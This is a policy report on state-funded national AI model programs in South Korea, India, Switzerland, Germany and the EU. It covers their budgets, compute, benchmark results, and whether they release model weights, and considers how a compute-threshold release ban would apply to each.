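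Sources disagree about when the ministry will name the two winners because the official date moved from the end of 2026 to early 2027. Herald Economy's *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SK텔레콤·업스테이지 ‘통과’…모티프 ‘탈락’* (2026) gave the original date. 박 (2026), in *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*, published on practically the same day, gave the later one. The third round began in September and runs until the end of January, and the ministry expects to finish the evaluation in mid-February 2027.

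It was also briefly unclear whether the two winners would receive the support they had been promised. At a press briefing on 2 October, Ryu said the ministry was still considering this, but that night the ministry clarified that the support would continue. *독파모 끝까지 간다…프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진* (이, 2026) describes a briefing at which reporters kept asking the same questions because they could not get a definite answer.

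### A second project, ten times the size

The confusion came from a new plan. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of the model that the US government later suspended, and the ministry began asking companies and experts whether its contest was still adequate. The companies and experts said that competition had moved to a different level and that Korea should concentrate its resources instead of dividing them among several teams.

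The ministry now wants to put 4.7 trillion won, or about $3.5 billion, into a separate "frontier AI" project, ten times the estimated budget of the contest. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion for training data. Private investors would also have to contribute. An opposition lawmaker, Park Jeong-ha, put their share at 11 trillion won and the whole project at 16 trillion.

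The ministry planned to invite bids as soon as the National Assembly approved the 2027 budget in December, choose a developer as early as February, and start work soon afterwards. Much remained undecided in October, including whether to create a special company for the purpose and whether to admit foreign investors. The law to establish the fund that would finance the work was still a draft.

Ryu called it unrealistic to try to match the richest American companies but thought Korea could come close to China's best open-weight models, according to 안 (2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*. The trade newspaper ETNews reported a bolder aim of overtaking the Chinese models. Even Ryu's goal is ambitious, because the Chinese companies will have improved their models by the time a Korean one is ready.

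Bae says Korea needs both projects, one for ordinary industrial and public use and one for problems such as cyberattacks. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to choose the frontier model once it exists, and doubts that the contest would then have a purpose (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). He is probably right about demanding work, but a bank or ministry that only needs to summarise Korean documents may still prefer a smaller model that costs less to run.

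Korea will have plenty of room for the chips. Kan and colleagues describe plans, announced in July, for data centres with 8.4 gigawatts of capacity by 2029 and 18.4 gigawatts by 2035, at a total cost of $919 billion. SK Group, SK Telecom's parent, is to build most of them. Much of the capacity will probably go to customers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but the government could direct some of it to a national model. The chips would still have to come from Nvidia, even though Korean companies make much of the memory in them.

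#### Would Korea publish the frontier model?

The ministry has not said whether the frontier project will release its weights. In their interviews and testimony that October, neither Bae nor Ryu promised a release or ruled one out.

The frontier project may take a more closed approach than the contest. The ministry subsidizes the contest's teams, but in the frontier project it intends to buy shares, and private shareholders will want a return on theirs. Mistral earns money from open-weight models, but it has kept some of its strongest models closed to provide such a return. Ryu has also described the future model as a national security asset. The government wants it partly to find and repair software flaws, and may hesitate to give attackers the same capability by releasing the weights.

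However, officials compare the project with Chinese models that anyone can download. Korean companies would have little reason to pay for access to a closed national model if an equally good Chinese one were free. The ministry also says it wants the new project to draw on the contest's technology and people, and those teams are used to publishing their work.

The change from grants to shares gives the government more influence over whether to release a model. Bae told the National Assembly that the ministry had first meant to give the frontier work to the contest's two winners. It changed its mind because giving one company 10,000 chips would have looked like favouritism, as 서 (2026), *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*, reports. Restraint was not the motive, but a state that owns a large part of the developer could vote against a release or insist on a veto, which is easiest to obtain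 before it invests. It has no such power over SK Telecom or LG.

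## India: subsidised chips and models for Indian languages

India's government keeps adding to the national developers it supports, while South Korea's ministry is cutting its field to two. By August 2026, India had picked twenty proposals for support: twelve for large multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, and eight for small language models, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). CNAS counts eleven sovereign AI projects in India, more than in any other country. The two best-known model developers are Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, and BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay.

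The state helps developers mostly by discounting the chips they rent. This makes the program cheap but gives the government little control over what the developers do afterwards.

### A discount on rented chips

The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 10,371.92 crore rupees (about $1.1 billion) over five years. *Democratising AI in India*, published by the government's Press Information Bureau on 10 February 2026, reports that the mission had made more than 38,000 GPUs available at 65 rupees (about 70 US cents) an hour, nearly a third of the global average price. The pool also has 1,050 TPUs, Google's AI chips.

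Private cloud companies own these chips. By August the mission had approved fifteen such companies, and Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* lists data centres in six cities, from Mumbai to Jamnagar. Chips spread over so many sites are much more useful for hundreds of small projects than for training one very large model, which needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them.

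By August, the government had approved 237 projects for a total of 9.3 million subsidised chip-hours. The average project received about 39,000, enough to run an eight-chip server for seven months. All 38,000 chips could supply the 9.3 million hours in ten days. The count may exclude the big model developers, because Sarvam's 4,096 chips alone would use that many hours in about three months.

Sources disagree about how much of model developers' computing costs the government pays. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Stack* (4 February 2026) says the government covers up to 25% through grants and equity. Pratyush Kumar, a co-founder of Sarvam, put the discount at 40%. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* quotes an unnamed person who said that developers of foundation models got free computing and everyone else got a 40% subsidy. Kumar was defending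 Sarvam against complaints about public support when he gave his figure, so he had a reason to say 40% rather than 100%.

### What the state gets for its money

The mission invited proposals for foundation models on 30 January 2025 and had received 506 by the end of April. According to IndiaAI's *Information Webinar on Call for Proposals for India's Foundation AI Models*, it offered grants or computing credits first, released as developers reached agreed milestones, and equity funding later. The government therefore expected to become a shareholder in some of the companies it helped.

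The government planned to take a 1% to 2% stake in Sarvam through instruments that convert the chip subsidy into shares, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) puts the subsidy at 98.68 crore rupees, or about $11 million. That is roughly 0.7% of the $1.5 billion at which investors valued Sarvam in June 2026, so the price looks fair to taxpayers, although a 2% stake would not let the government block a model release.

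The government also has the right to use the models for the public good, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*. The article quotes a mission official as saying that developers could start from existing open-source models if they convinced the experts judging the proposals. South Korea, by contrast, eliminated Naver for borrowing two encoders.

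India does not appear to have announced a general requirement to publish models. When the government chose Sarvam in April 2025, it described the planned model as "open source" (Press Information Bureau, 2025), so openness was probably part of Sarvam's offer. Elsewhere, the state decides whether a model should be open according to its purpose. The national research funder, ANRF, asks for open-weight scientific models in its *AI for Science and Engineering (AI-SE)* mission. A naval project run through iDEX, a defence innovation program, makes the weights, code and training data the exclusive property of the Indian Navy.

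### Sarvam

The government selected Sarvam on 26 April 2025 to build a model with 120 billion parameters. Less than a month later, Sarvam published Sarvam-M, a further-trained version of the French model Mistral Small. Critics did not see this as sovereign AI, and Build Fast with AI's *Sarvam 105B* (2026) presents the models Sarvam later trained from scratch as an answer to them. The criticism was fair as a comment on Sarvam's abilities at the time, but Sarvam-M came too soon after the selection to be the model the government had ordered.

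At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi on 18 February 2026, Sarvam showed the model it had promised, which was somewhat smaller than planned, and a second model with 30 billion parameters. It released the weights of both in early March on Hugging Face and on AIKosh, the government's site for models and datasets.

| Weights published | Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Starting point | Pre-training tokens |
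|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Sarvam-M | 23.6 billion | All | Mistral Small | – |
| March 2026 | Sarvam-30B | 32 billion | 2.4 billion | From scratch | 16 trillion |
| March 2026 | Sarvam-105B | 106 billion | 10.3 billion | From scratch | 12 trillion |
| November 2026 | Sarvam-105B-1711 | 105 billion | 10.3 billion | Upgrade of Sarvam-105B | – |

All four are under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

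Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports that the company trained both March models entirely in India on the mission's chips. The training text included code, web pages, mathematics and synthetic data, and a substantial share was in the ten most widely spoken Indian languages. Sarvam published the weights and its Indian-language test but not the training text, so the models are open-weight rather than fully open.

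In Business Today's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (2026), Kumar said that Sarvam had built everything from scratch, "with no data dependency". By the company's own description, however, it took fine-tuning questions from open datasets, though it wrote the answers itself, and used other developers' open models to filter out tasks that were too easy or too hard. These practices are ordinary and involve much less borrowing than the final training of the Emirati K2 Horizon, which used examples from two Chinese models.

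Pre-training the 105-billion-parameter model took about 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming six operations per active parameter per token. That is three times as much as Saudi Arabia's from-scratch ALLaM and less than a third as much as K2 Horizon's flagship. A cluster of 4,096 H100s running at a third of its top speed would finish pre-training in about a week. Sarvam needed its chips for much longer, since a developer also has to run experiments, generate synthetic data and do reinforcement learning. Still, Sarvam could probably have trained a considerably larger model on its chips, and was more likely limited by experience or time.

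### How the models do in English

Sarvam compared its larger model with three open-weight models of similar size and found that it performed about as well. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 81.7, and the others scored between 80.8 and 82.7. It scored highest on Tau2, which tests customer-service tasks that require tools. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing bugs in real software, it scored 45.0, while GLM-4.5-Air from China's Z.ai scored 57.6.

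The results of an outside test were less favourable. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), published in April, gave the larger model 18 on the Intelligence Index and the smaller one 12, compared with 23 for GLM-4.5-Air, 27 for Mistral Small 4 and 33 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. (Artificial Analysis has since changed the scale, so these scores are not comparable with the Korean scores from August.) The smaller model uses fewer active parameters than its rivals, which makes it cheaper to run and explains some of its gap. Active parameters do not explain why the larger model scored below gpt-oss-120b, which has only about half as many.

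The worst results came on command-line tasks, where Sarvam's larger model passed 1.5% and GLM-4.5-Air passed 20.5%. Both Sarvam models also often made up answers, which gave them scores of −60 and −72 on a test that penalises wrong answers but lets a model decline to answer. This matters more to a bank or a ministry than the overall index, because a confident wrong answer about a pension rule does more harm than no answer. The larger model beat GLM-4.5-Air on the agent tasks in the index, which agrees with Sarvam's own result on Tau2.

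Sarvam released an upgrade, Sarvam-105B-1711, on 22 November. 葉 (2026) reports in *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行* that its average score on eight tests of conversational agents rose from 42.6 to 73.9. The tests are Sarvam's own, and the company warns in the model card that they are no substitute for an audit in a real bank, call centre or government office. In the card for the first version, *Sarvam 105B FP8*, Sarvam AI had placed the model within a narrow margin of frontier models. In November Kumar instead called the upgrade one of the best models in the class of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. This claim is more believable and more useful to most Indian customers.

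### How they do in Indian languages

Indian languages are the main reason for the program, but almost all the evidence of how well the models handle them comes from Sarvam. The company wrote 110 questions in English, 50 on general conversation and the rest on science, mathematics and coding. It then translated them into the 22 languages listed in India's constitution, each in its own script and in the Roman letters people use when texting. Google's Gemini 3 compared pairs of answers for fluency, correct language and script, usefulness and length. Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model won 90% of its comparisons on average, and its smaller model won 89%.

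These results are impressive, but the test has weaknesses. Its questions are translated from English, so they test how well a model writes Tamil but barely test what it knows about Tamil Nadu. Gemini may also be an unreliable judge of languages with little text online, such as Santali. And Sarvam used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to write the reference answers, so it relied on two American models to decide what a good answer was. Sarvam presumably chose them because they knew the subject and could read the languages. The test can therefore show that Sarvam's model beats other open-weight models of its size, but not that it beats frontier models.

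Sarvam's results depend heavily on the choice of test. In March the company described its original model as significantly better in Indian languages than every other model it had evaluated. On the Indian-language measure it used in November, that model scored only 30.1, while the upgrade scored 79.1. Sarvam's current documentation, *Sarvam 105B*, lists ten Indian languages and English, fewer than the 22 in its test. No outside organisation appears to have published a comparable test of either version.

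Sarvam has a firmer advantage in its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Other models often split words in Indian languages into many tokens, as Llama 2 did with Arabic, and customers pay for each token. Sarvam reports that its tokenizer needs fewer tokens per word than other open ones, particularly in Odia, Santali and Manipuri, which anyone can check by counting tokens rather than relying on a judge.

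The upgrade is also cheap to run. A compressed version takes up 65 gigabytes and fits on a single workstation graphics card, and Sarvam charges a blended rate of about $0.15 per million tokens, down from $0.44. A district office could run the model on its own machine and never send a citizen's file to another company. Frontier models reason and program far better and already write the major Indian languages, but their developers don't let anyone run them on local hardware.

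### Chinese models on Indian servers

On 16 November 2026 Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that rents access to eight models running on chips in India. Faisal, citing other reports, says that Chinese companies developed six of them. The next day Vivek Raghavan, a Sarvam co-founder, told the Bengaluru Tech Summit that India was "exporting data and importing intelligence", according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) reports that a backlash followed online.

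Critics thought a company the state had chosen to build an Indian model should not be selling DeepSeek's. Kumar replied that hosting DeepSeek's model did not conflict with training an Indian one, and that the government had paid Sarvam nothing directly, since the subsidies went to the cloud companies. Sarvam also said that Token Factory runs on chips it obtained privately, and that its access to subsidised chips had ended in March.

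Hosting Chinese weights brings control over data and access, as in Saudi Arabia. It doesn't improve India's ability to train the next model, though the income from hosting might. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan blame policy more than Sarvam. They argue that India has backed selected champions without building the industry around them, and that Sarvam's choices follow from this. Sarvam's funding partly supports their argument. The company raised $234 million in June, more than twenty times the value of its chip subsidy, and its investors will want revenue well before a frontier model could provide any.

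### BharatGen and Param2

BharatGen is closer to the state than Sarvam, because a public institute leads it. It showed its Param2 model at the Delhi summit. Kashmir Life's *IndiaAI Mission* describes Param2 as supporting 22 Indian languages and being strong in coding, reasoning and mathematics. This is the government's description, and no independent test appears to support it. Artificial Analysis called the two Sarvam models the largest that India had trained from scratch, so Param2 is presumably smaller than Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model.

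BharatGen also trains from scratch, and *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* lists it among the projects that release their weights. The list predates Param2, so it is evidence of BharatGen's usual practice but not of the terms that apply to Param2.

Some official accounts praise the summit's models more highly. Construction World reports that they sometimes beat frontier models on regional tests, especially in understanding documents. This may well be true of reading scanned pages in Indian scripts, but that is a narrow task that American companies have little reason to perfect, and doing it better would not make the summit's models frontier models.

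### AI as public infrastructure

The government bases its argument for openness on two systems that most Indians use. UPI lets people send money between accounts at different banks from any app, and Aadhaar gives residents a digital identity. The February document presents AI as following the same path, with openness and low prices spreading the benefits. The state would provide a common base, and thousands of companies would build on it.

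The comparison with UPI and Aadhaar is a good argument for cheap access to AI but a poor one for releasing weights. UPI and Aadhaar are open in that many companies can connect to them, but their operators still run them, set the rules, repair faults and can cut off fraudsters. A national model on government servers would resemble them more closely than open weights, which anyone can copy and alter. India could therefore accept a ban on releasing the weights of powerful models and still offer AI as public infrastructure, if it could run such models itself.

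India also argues on behalf of poorer countries. With Egypt and Kenya, it led a working group at the summit that promotes AI resources as "global public goods", a theme also found in the summit's declaration. Sarvam's licence is consistent with this, and its models could help people in Bangladesh, Nepal and Sri Lanka, which share languages with India. But India's partners have found Chinese models more useful. CNAS lists Egypt among the countries whose national models build on Alibaba's Qwen, and it names no Indian model among those that countries commonly build on.

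Both arguments reflect an objection to letting a few countries decide who gets a technology. The February document on the AI "stack" says AI should not remain limited to a few companies, institutions or countries. India has long objected to such arrangements, most famously by refusing to join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This objection is about who makes the rules, so it is harder to satisfy by putting a server in Delhi.

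India's releases so far are useful but modest. AIKosh had 7,541 datasets and 273 models in February 2026, but users had made only 26,000 downloads by the end of 2025, or about four for each item then on the site. Many developers probably get the same files from Hugging Face. Releasing the Sarvam models added very little risk, since gpt-oss-120b was already public and considerably stronger.

### Trillion-parameter plans and the money for them

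Both developers want to build much larger models. The government says that BharatGen's models will range from billions to trillions of parameters. According to Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*, Sarvam plans to train a model with more than a trillion parameters from scratch in India and price it at a fifth of what its foreign rivals charge.

India has enough chips to train one model on the scale of Mistral Large 4 if it concentrates them. That model has about a trillion parameters and took an estimated 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The 4,096 H100s that Sarvam once had could do that much computation in about four and a half months at a third of their peak speed. The government is also setting up a secure cluster of 3,000 newer chips for strategic uses. A training run of this size would probably cross a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which would give India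 a model that a restraint agreement might cover.

In July 2026 the cabinet approved 1.27 trillion rupees, about $14 billion, for Semicon 2.0, a program to build up semiconductor manufacturing (Business Today, *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore*, 2026). This was the largest new sum that year and twelve times the whole budget of the IndiaAI Mission. The cabinet does not appear to have approved a second phase of the mission. Even with the new factories, India will depend on Nvidia for many years. In a March statement, reproduced in TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission*, the IT ministry said that GPUs come primarily from one country.

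To train a trillion-parameter model, Sarvam would have to use private money or ask the government for chips again. If it asks, officials could demand control over the model's release in return for the subsidy, which they do not seem to have done the first time.

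## Switzerland, Germany and the EU: models built with public money

India's government subsidised Sarvam's chips but has not announced any say in what Sarvam releases. European governments that pay for academic AI projects want the results to be public. Universities and research institutes, with some help from companies, built Apertus in Switzerland, Soofi S in Germany and Prelude 9B for the EU. Anyone can download Apertus and Prelude, along with nearly everything needed to retrace their training. Soofi S is still in a restricted trial, but its developers promise to open it too.

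| | Apertus 70B | Soofi S | Prelude 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main funder | Swiss federal institutes of technology | German economy ministry | EU |
| Computer | Alps, Lugano | Deutsche Telekom's cloud, Munich | Leonardo, Bologna |
| Parameters | 70 billion | 31.6 billion, 3.2 billion active | 9.1 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 26.7 trillion | About 10 trillion |
| Estimated compute | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP |
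| Licence | Apache 2.0 | "Permissive", not yet named | Apache 2.0 |

The compute estimates assume six operations per active parameter per token.

### Apertus

Two federal universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, built the language model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which runs the Alps supercomputer. They released versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters in September 2025, together with checkpoints, the training code and the scripts that assemble the data. About 40% of the training text was in languages other than English.

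The developers wanted an open model that also complied with the law. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) has "compliant" in its subtitle and lists two advisers from Vischer, a Swiss law firm. The team left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even if earlier crawls had already collected the pages. People can also ask the developers to remove personal data. Since the developers can't edit copies on other people's machines, they planned to publish a filter for the model's answers and advised users to download a new one every six months.

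The Italian-speaking canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents, so its staff can translate a file without sending it to an outside company. This is a good example of what small governments gain from open weights, although a private copy of the model from ETH Zurich would have kept the documents just as safe, as a private copy from Mistral would for its customers.

Apertus is weak by current standards, especially at programming. In 2026, Soofi's developers tested its 70-billion-parameter version on HumanEval, a set of short coding problems. Apertus solved 30.2% of them, while the developers' own model solved 73.8%.

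### Soofi S

The German economy ministry funds Soofi, and the country's AI industry association coordinates it. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that lasted from 24 March to 13 May 2026. The model was trained on up to 512 Nvidia B200 chips in a new Deutsche Telekom data centre rather than on a public supercomputer, and the run took about 253,000 chip-hours. At $4 per chip-hour, it would cost about $1 million, which is very little for a national model.

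The Soofi S team saved effort by copying the architecture of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano without changes. Nvidia's public web collections also supplied half the text for the first and longest stage of training. But the weights started from random values, so the model would probably have passed the independence test that Naver failed in South Korea.

Soofi S handles long documents efficiently because 23 of its 52 layers use a design called Mamba. A standard model stores an entry for every earlier token and rereads them all for each new one, which becomes slow with long documents. A Mamba layer keeps a fixed-size summary instead, and only six layers in Soofi S store the full record. With 32 requests of 40,000 tokens each, a single B200 GPU produced about 4,800 tokens a second, nine times as many as with Mistral's Ministral 3 14B. That would save a lot of money for a manufacturer whose staff query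 long technical manuals all day.

#### What the German data added

Soofi S and Nemotron share an architecture, so comparing them gives a fairly good measure of how much the German team's data helped. Languages other than English made up about 5% of Nvidia's training mixture. German alone made up 7.2% of Soofi's mixture in the first stage and 15.3% in the second. Soofi S averaged 85.3 on German tests, compared with 80.7 for Nemotron, and its English average was slightly higher too. It scored 15 points higher on one test of German proficiency, but slightly lower on competition mathematics in German.

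Droste and colleagues compared Soofi S with 15 other open models, all tested before any training as chatbots. These are the average scores of the main ones:

| Model | Developer | English | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | Alibaba | 81.3 | 87.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 79.0 | 85.1 |
| Ministral 3 14B | Mistral | 77.8 | 84.3 |
| Soofi S | Soofi | 77.3 | 85.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Nvidia | 76.7 | 80.7 |
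| Olmo 3 32B | Allen Institute for AI | 75.8 | 74.7 |
| Apertus 70B | EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS | 71.1 | 79.4 |

Soofi S beat Apertus in both languages with about a twelfth of the training compute. This is partly because other models had written or reworked much of its training text, and this estimate of its compute leaves out what those models used. A cap on training compute would not count that compute either.

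Two of the team's claims need qualifying. Droste and colleagues write that Soofi S outperforms every European sovereign model in the comparison, but this holds only if Mistral is excluded, because its Ministral model has a higher English average. Alibaba's model, which has about the same number of active parameters, is better at German than Soofi S. The team also reports that Soofi S has the best average coding scores of all 16 models, but on LBPP, a coding test designed to avoid problems that models may have seen in training, it scored 31.0 and Nemotron scored 38.1.

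#### A mistake that outsiders found

Soofi's training data included paraphrased questions from the training portions of 25 standard benchmarks, a common practice. By mistake, it also included questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science that has no training portion. GPQA's publishers had released the whole test in one file with the default label "train", and Soofi's software selected files by label.

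The team had seen the model's score on the hardest part of GPQA rise from 32.3 to 43.4 but suspected nothing, because other scores were rising too. Soon after the first version of the report appeared, readers of the published dataset recognised GPQA questions in it. Droste and colleagues confirmed the error, found three more benchmarks with the same problem, and recalculated every model's average without GPQA.

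This is a strong argument for publishing training data, because an outsider could not have proved the same thing about a model like Mistral Large 4, whose data is secret. But these readers did not need the weights, because the dataset was enough to prove it.

#### Promised, but not yet open

*AI made in Germany* (Ermisch, 2026) stated in September that any company could download Soofi S. But on the model's download page, Soofi calls it a closed beta, "not an open release", and limits it to selected partners until a final version is ready. No open release seems to have followed by early December.

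Soofi paid for an archive of 193 million articles from 916 German newspapers and trade publications, which it may train on but not share. The archive made up 1.3% of the training data in the first stage. Outsiders could assemble about 99% of the mixture themselves, so Soofi S should be nearly fully open once the weights are released.

### Prelude 9B

Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague leads OpenEuroLLM, the consortium behind Prelude. In *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma*, Sedlák puts its budget at about 860 million Czech crowns (roughly €35 million), mostly from grants. Companies such as Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's LightOn also take part.

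OpenEuroLLM's early December 2026 announcement, *Prelude 9B*, confirms that the consortium trained the model on about 10 trillion tokens with 1,024 of Leonardo's Nvidia A100 chips, a type that dates from 2020. At a third of the chips' top speed, training would have taken about two months. The architecture closely follows Alibaba's Qwen 3, but the weights are the consortium's own.

The training text covers 35 languages, but 80% of it is English, mathematics and code. OpenEuroLLM also built a tokenizer for European languages with a vocabulary of about 262,000 entries. On Wikipedia articles in 38 languages, it needed 2.12 tokens per word, versus 2.31 for a version with half the vocabulary, according to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026). The model therefore has about 8% fewer tokens to process for the same text.

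The announcement gives no scores. OpenEuroLLM ranks Prelude among the strongest open models it evaluated on multilingual tests, and calls it broadly competitive in English with fully open models of similar size. The consortium chose the models for comparison, but it published the underlying results so others can check them.

Prelude only continues text and can't yet hold a conversation. OpenEuroLLM warns that the model has had no safety training and refuses nothing. A version that follows instructions was due within weeks. The consortium has published the weights, code, logs and most of the data, and was still preparing the data from the final phase of training. GeekRadar notes that nobody can reconstruct the entire training run until this data is out.

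### Why these projects publish almost by default

Public funders usually want everyone to be able to use what they fund. On its home page, *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe*, the OpenEuroLLM consortium promises models that are "truly open", including their data, documentation and code. The consortium does not appear to have published its grant agreement, so it's unclear whether keeping a model private would breach it, but doing so would defeat the project's declared purpose.

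Germany has a further reason to make its model free. Its ministry supports Soofi in the context of IPCEI-CIS, a European cloud-computing program under special state-aid rules. These rules let governments subsidise industrial projects only if the benefits spread beyond the companies that receive the money, and a free model is an easy way to meet that condition.

Researchers also have their own reasons to release models openly. They get jobs and grants by publishing, and colleagues take a result more seriously if they can check it. Unlike a company, a university doesn't lose sales when it gives a good model away.

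The law plays a smaller part than the other pressures. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and KIberblick's *Prelude 9B* (2026) notes that Prelude comes with one. But a consortium could publish this summary and still keep its model's weights private.

Publishing a model can become so routine that nobody decides whether to do it. In July, months before the announcement, OpenEuroLLM was posting checkpoints of Prelude while it was still being trained on Leonardo. The run saved a checkpoint about every 20 billion tokens. By the time the model was finished, people had been downloading earlier versions for months, so a safety test at the end could have held back only the last improvements. This is harmless for a model of Prelude's size, since much stronger ones are freely available.

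### What a consortium could do under a release ban

If a treaty forbade publishing the weights of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, all three of these models would still be legal to publish. Apertus 70B is the closest to that limit, and would have exceeded it if its developers had used 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. A consortium would know in advance that its model would exceed the limit, because it sets the number of parameters and tokens before training starts.

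In many cases it could simply train a smaller model. Translating cantonal documents or studying how a model learns Finnish doesn't require 10^25 FLOP.

If the researchers did need a larger model, they could keep the weights at the supercomputing centre and let approved colleagues use them there. Statistical offices already let researchers analyse sensitive records without taking copies. Soofi's beta shows that an academic consortium can limit access, but it doesn't show how to secure the weights, because approved partners download them. With a dozen institutes and a changing group of students and visitors, somebody would probably leak or steal a valuable model unless the consortium kept it in one place and guarded it well. The centre would also have to answer requests around the clock, whereas supercomputers mostly run jobs from a queue.

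A consortium that posts checkpoints during training would have to stop well before the threshold. Otherwise it could lawfully publish a checkpoint at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could finish the run with about a hundredth of the total compute. If the compute used to train that checkpoint counted toward the threshold, publishing the finished model would be illegal, but a criminal group could still use it privately.

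Whether to publish data and code is a harder choice. Publishing them lets outsiders catch mistakes like Soofi's, but it also provides a way around a release ban, as K2 Horizon's data and code would. A treaty could allow publication if inspectors tracked large computing clusters, but allowing it without that tracking would be much riskier.

Even so, these consortia would be among the easiest developers to hold to the treaty, because the governments that signed it would also fund the research and could change the terms of the next grant. They would not have to compensate shareholders, as they might with Mistral. The researchers would complain, with good reason, about losing some freedom to publish, but they could hardly train a model of that size without public money.

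### Would the duty to publish carry over to gigafactories?

Academic projects in Europe have had too little computing power for this to matter. In December 2025 OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced that it had won more than 10 million chip-hours on four public supercomputers: Leonardo, Finland's LUMI, Germany's Jupiter and Spain's MareNostrum 5. If the consortium used all those hours for one training run at a third of the chips' top speed, it would get about 4 × 10^24 FLOP if they were all on Leonardo, or 1.2 × 10^25 if they were all on Jupiter, which has newer chips. Its next model, with 32 billion parameters, would take only about 2 × 10^24 FLOP if trained on as much text as Prelude.

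The EU's planned AI gigafactories are far larger. When the European Commission announced them in February 2025, it expected each to have about 100,000 advanced chips. Even if these were only H100s, one site could do 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in three months, about 40 times the compute used to train Apertus 70B.

Developers would probably have no duty to publish most models trained in the gigafactories, because that duty comes with research grants rather than with use of the facilities. Companies are due to provide much of the gigafactories' funding, and a tenant that pays for its chips will expect to be free to keep its weights private. Mistral's record suggests that such tenants would publish some models and sell access to others.

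Governments, however, will get some of the computing time in return for their investment, and may give it to research consortia on the usual terms. A tenth of one gigafactory for three months would be enough to exceed 10^25 FLOP. In October 2025 the Commission also announced plans for competitions to develop open frontier models, with free supercomputer time for the winners. Such a scheme would extend the expectation of openness to the same models that a restraint agreement would cover.

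The Commission could avoid this with a clause in the grant that lets it delay or stop publication if a model passes a compute threshold or fails a safety test. The idea would be familiar to European researchers because the rules of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research program, already call for their data to be "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". The clause would be easy to include before the winners sign, but adding it later would mean reopening the whole agreement.

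## Why most programs release their weights, and which do not

European research funders expect developers to publish their models, but most governments elsewhere also end up with public models. Pablo Chavez, a co-author of the CNAS index, sorted its 50 language-model projects by what each had done with its weights as of January 2026.

| Weights | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public, under a permissive licence | 26 | 52% |
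| Public, with restrictions | 11 | 22% |
| Promised but not yet public | 6 | 12% |
| Closed | 3 | 6% |
| Unclear | 4 | 8% |

The restrictions range from crediting the developer to a ban on commercial use.

In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, Chavez puts the share of programs that release their weights at roughly 86%, but this includes six that have only promised to do so. Without them, the share is 37 of 50, or 74%. Promised releases can take a long time. Chavez lists Germany's Soofi among the projects that release their weights, but its model was still in a closed trial in early December.

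The count probably misses some closed models. CNAS finds projects by monitoring Hugging Face, government documents and the press, and it drops those with too little evidence, so a model that an intelligence agency trained in secret would not appear. A developer can also publish a small model and keep a stronger one private, as Humain does with ALLaM. Still, closed projects would outnumber open ones only if CNAS had missed more than thirty closed projects.

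### What a government gains by publishing

Most of these models are weaker than Chinese ones that anyone can download free, so few customers would pay for them. Publishing the weights therefore costs little revenue and might attract users, though it has attracted few so far. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026), Chinese models recently accounted for 50 to 60% of new adoption of open models, and American ones for 25 to 30%. That leaves between 10 and 25% for all other countries, including France. A.X K2, the winner of South Korea's second round, was downloaded fewer than 7,000 times in a month.

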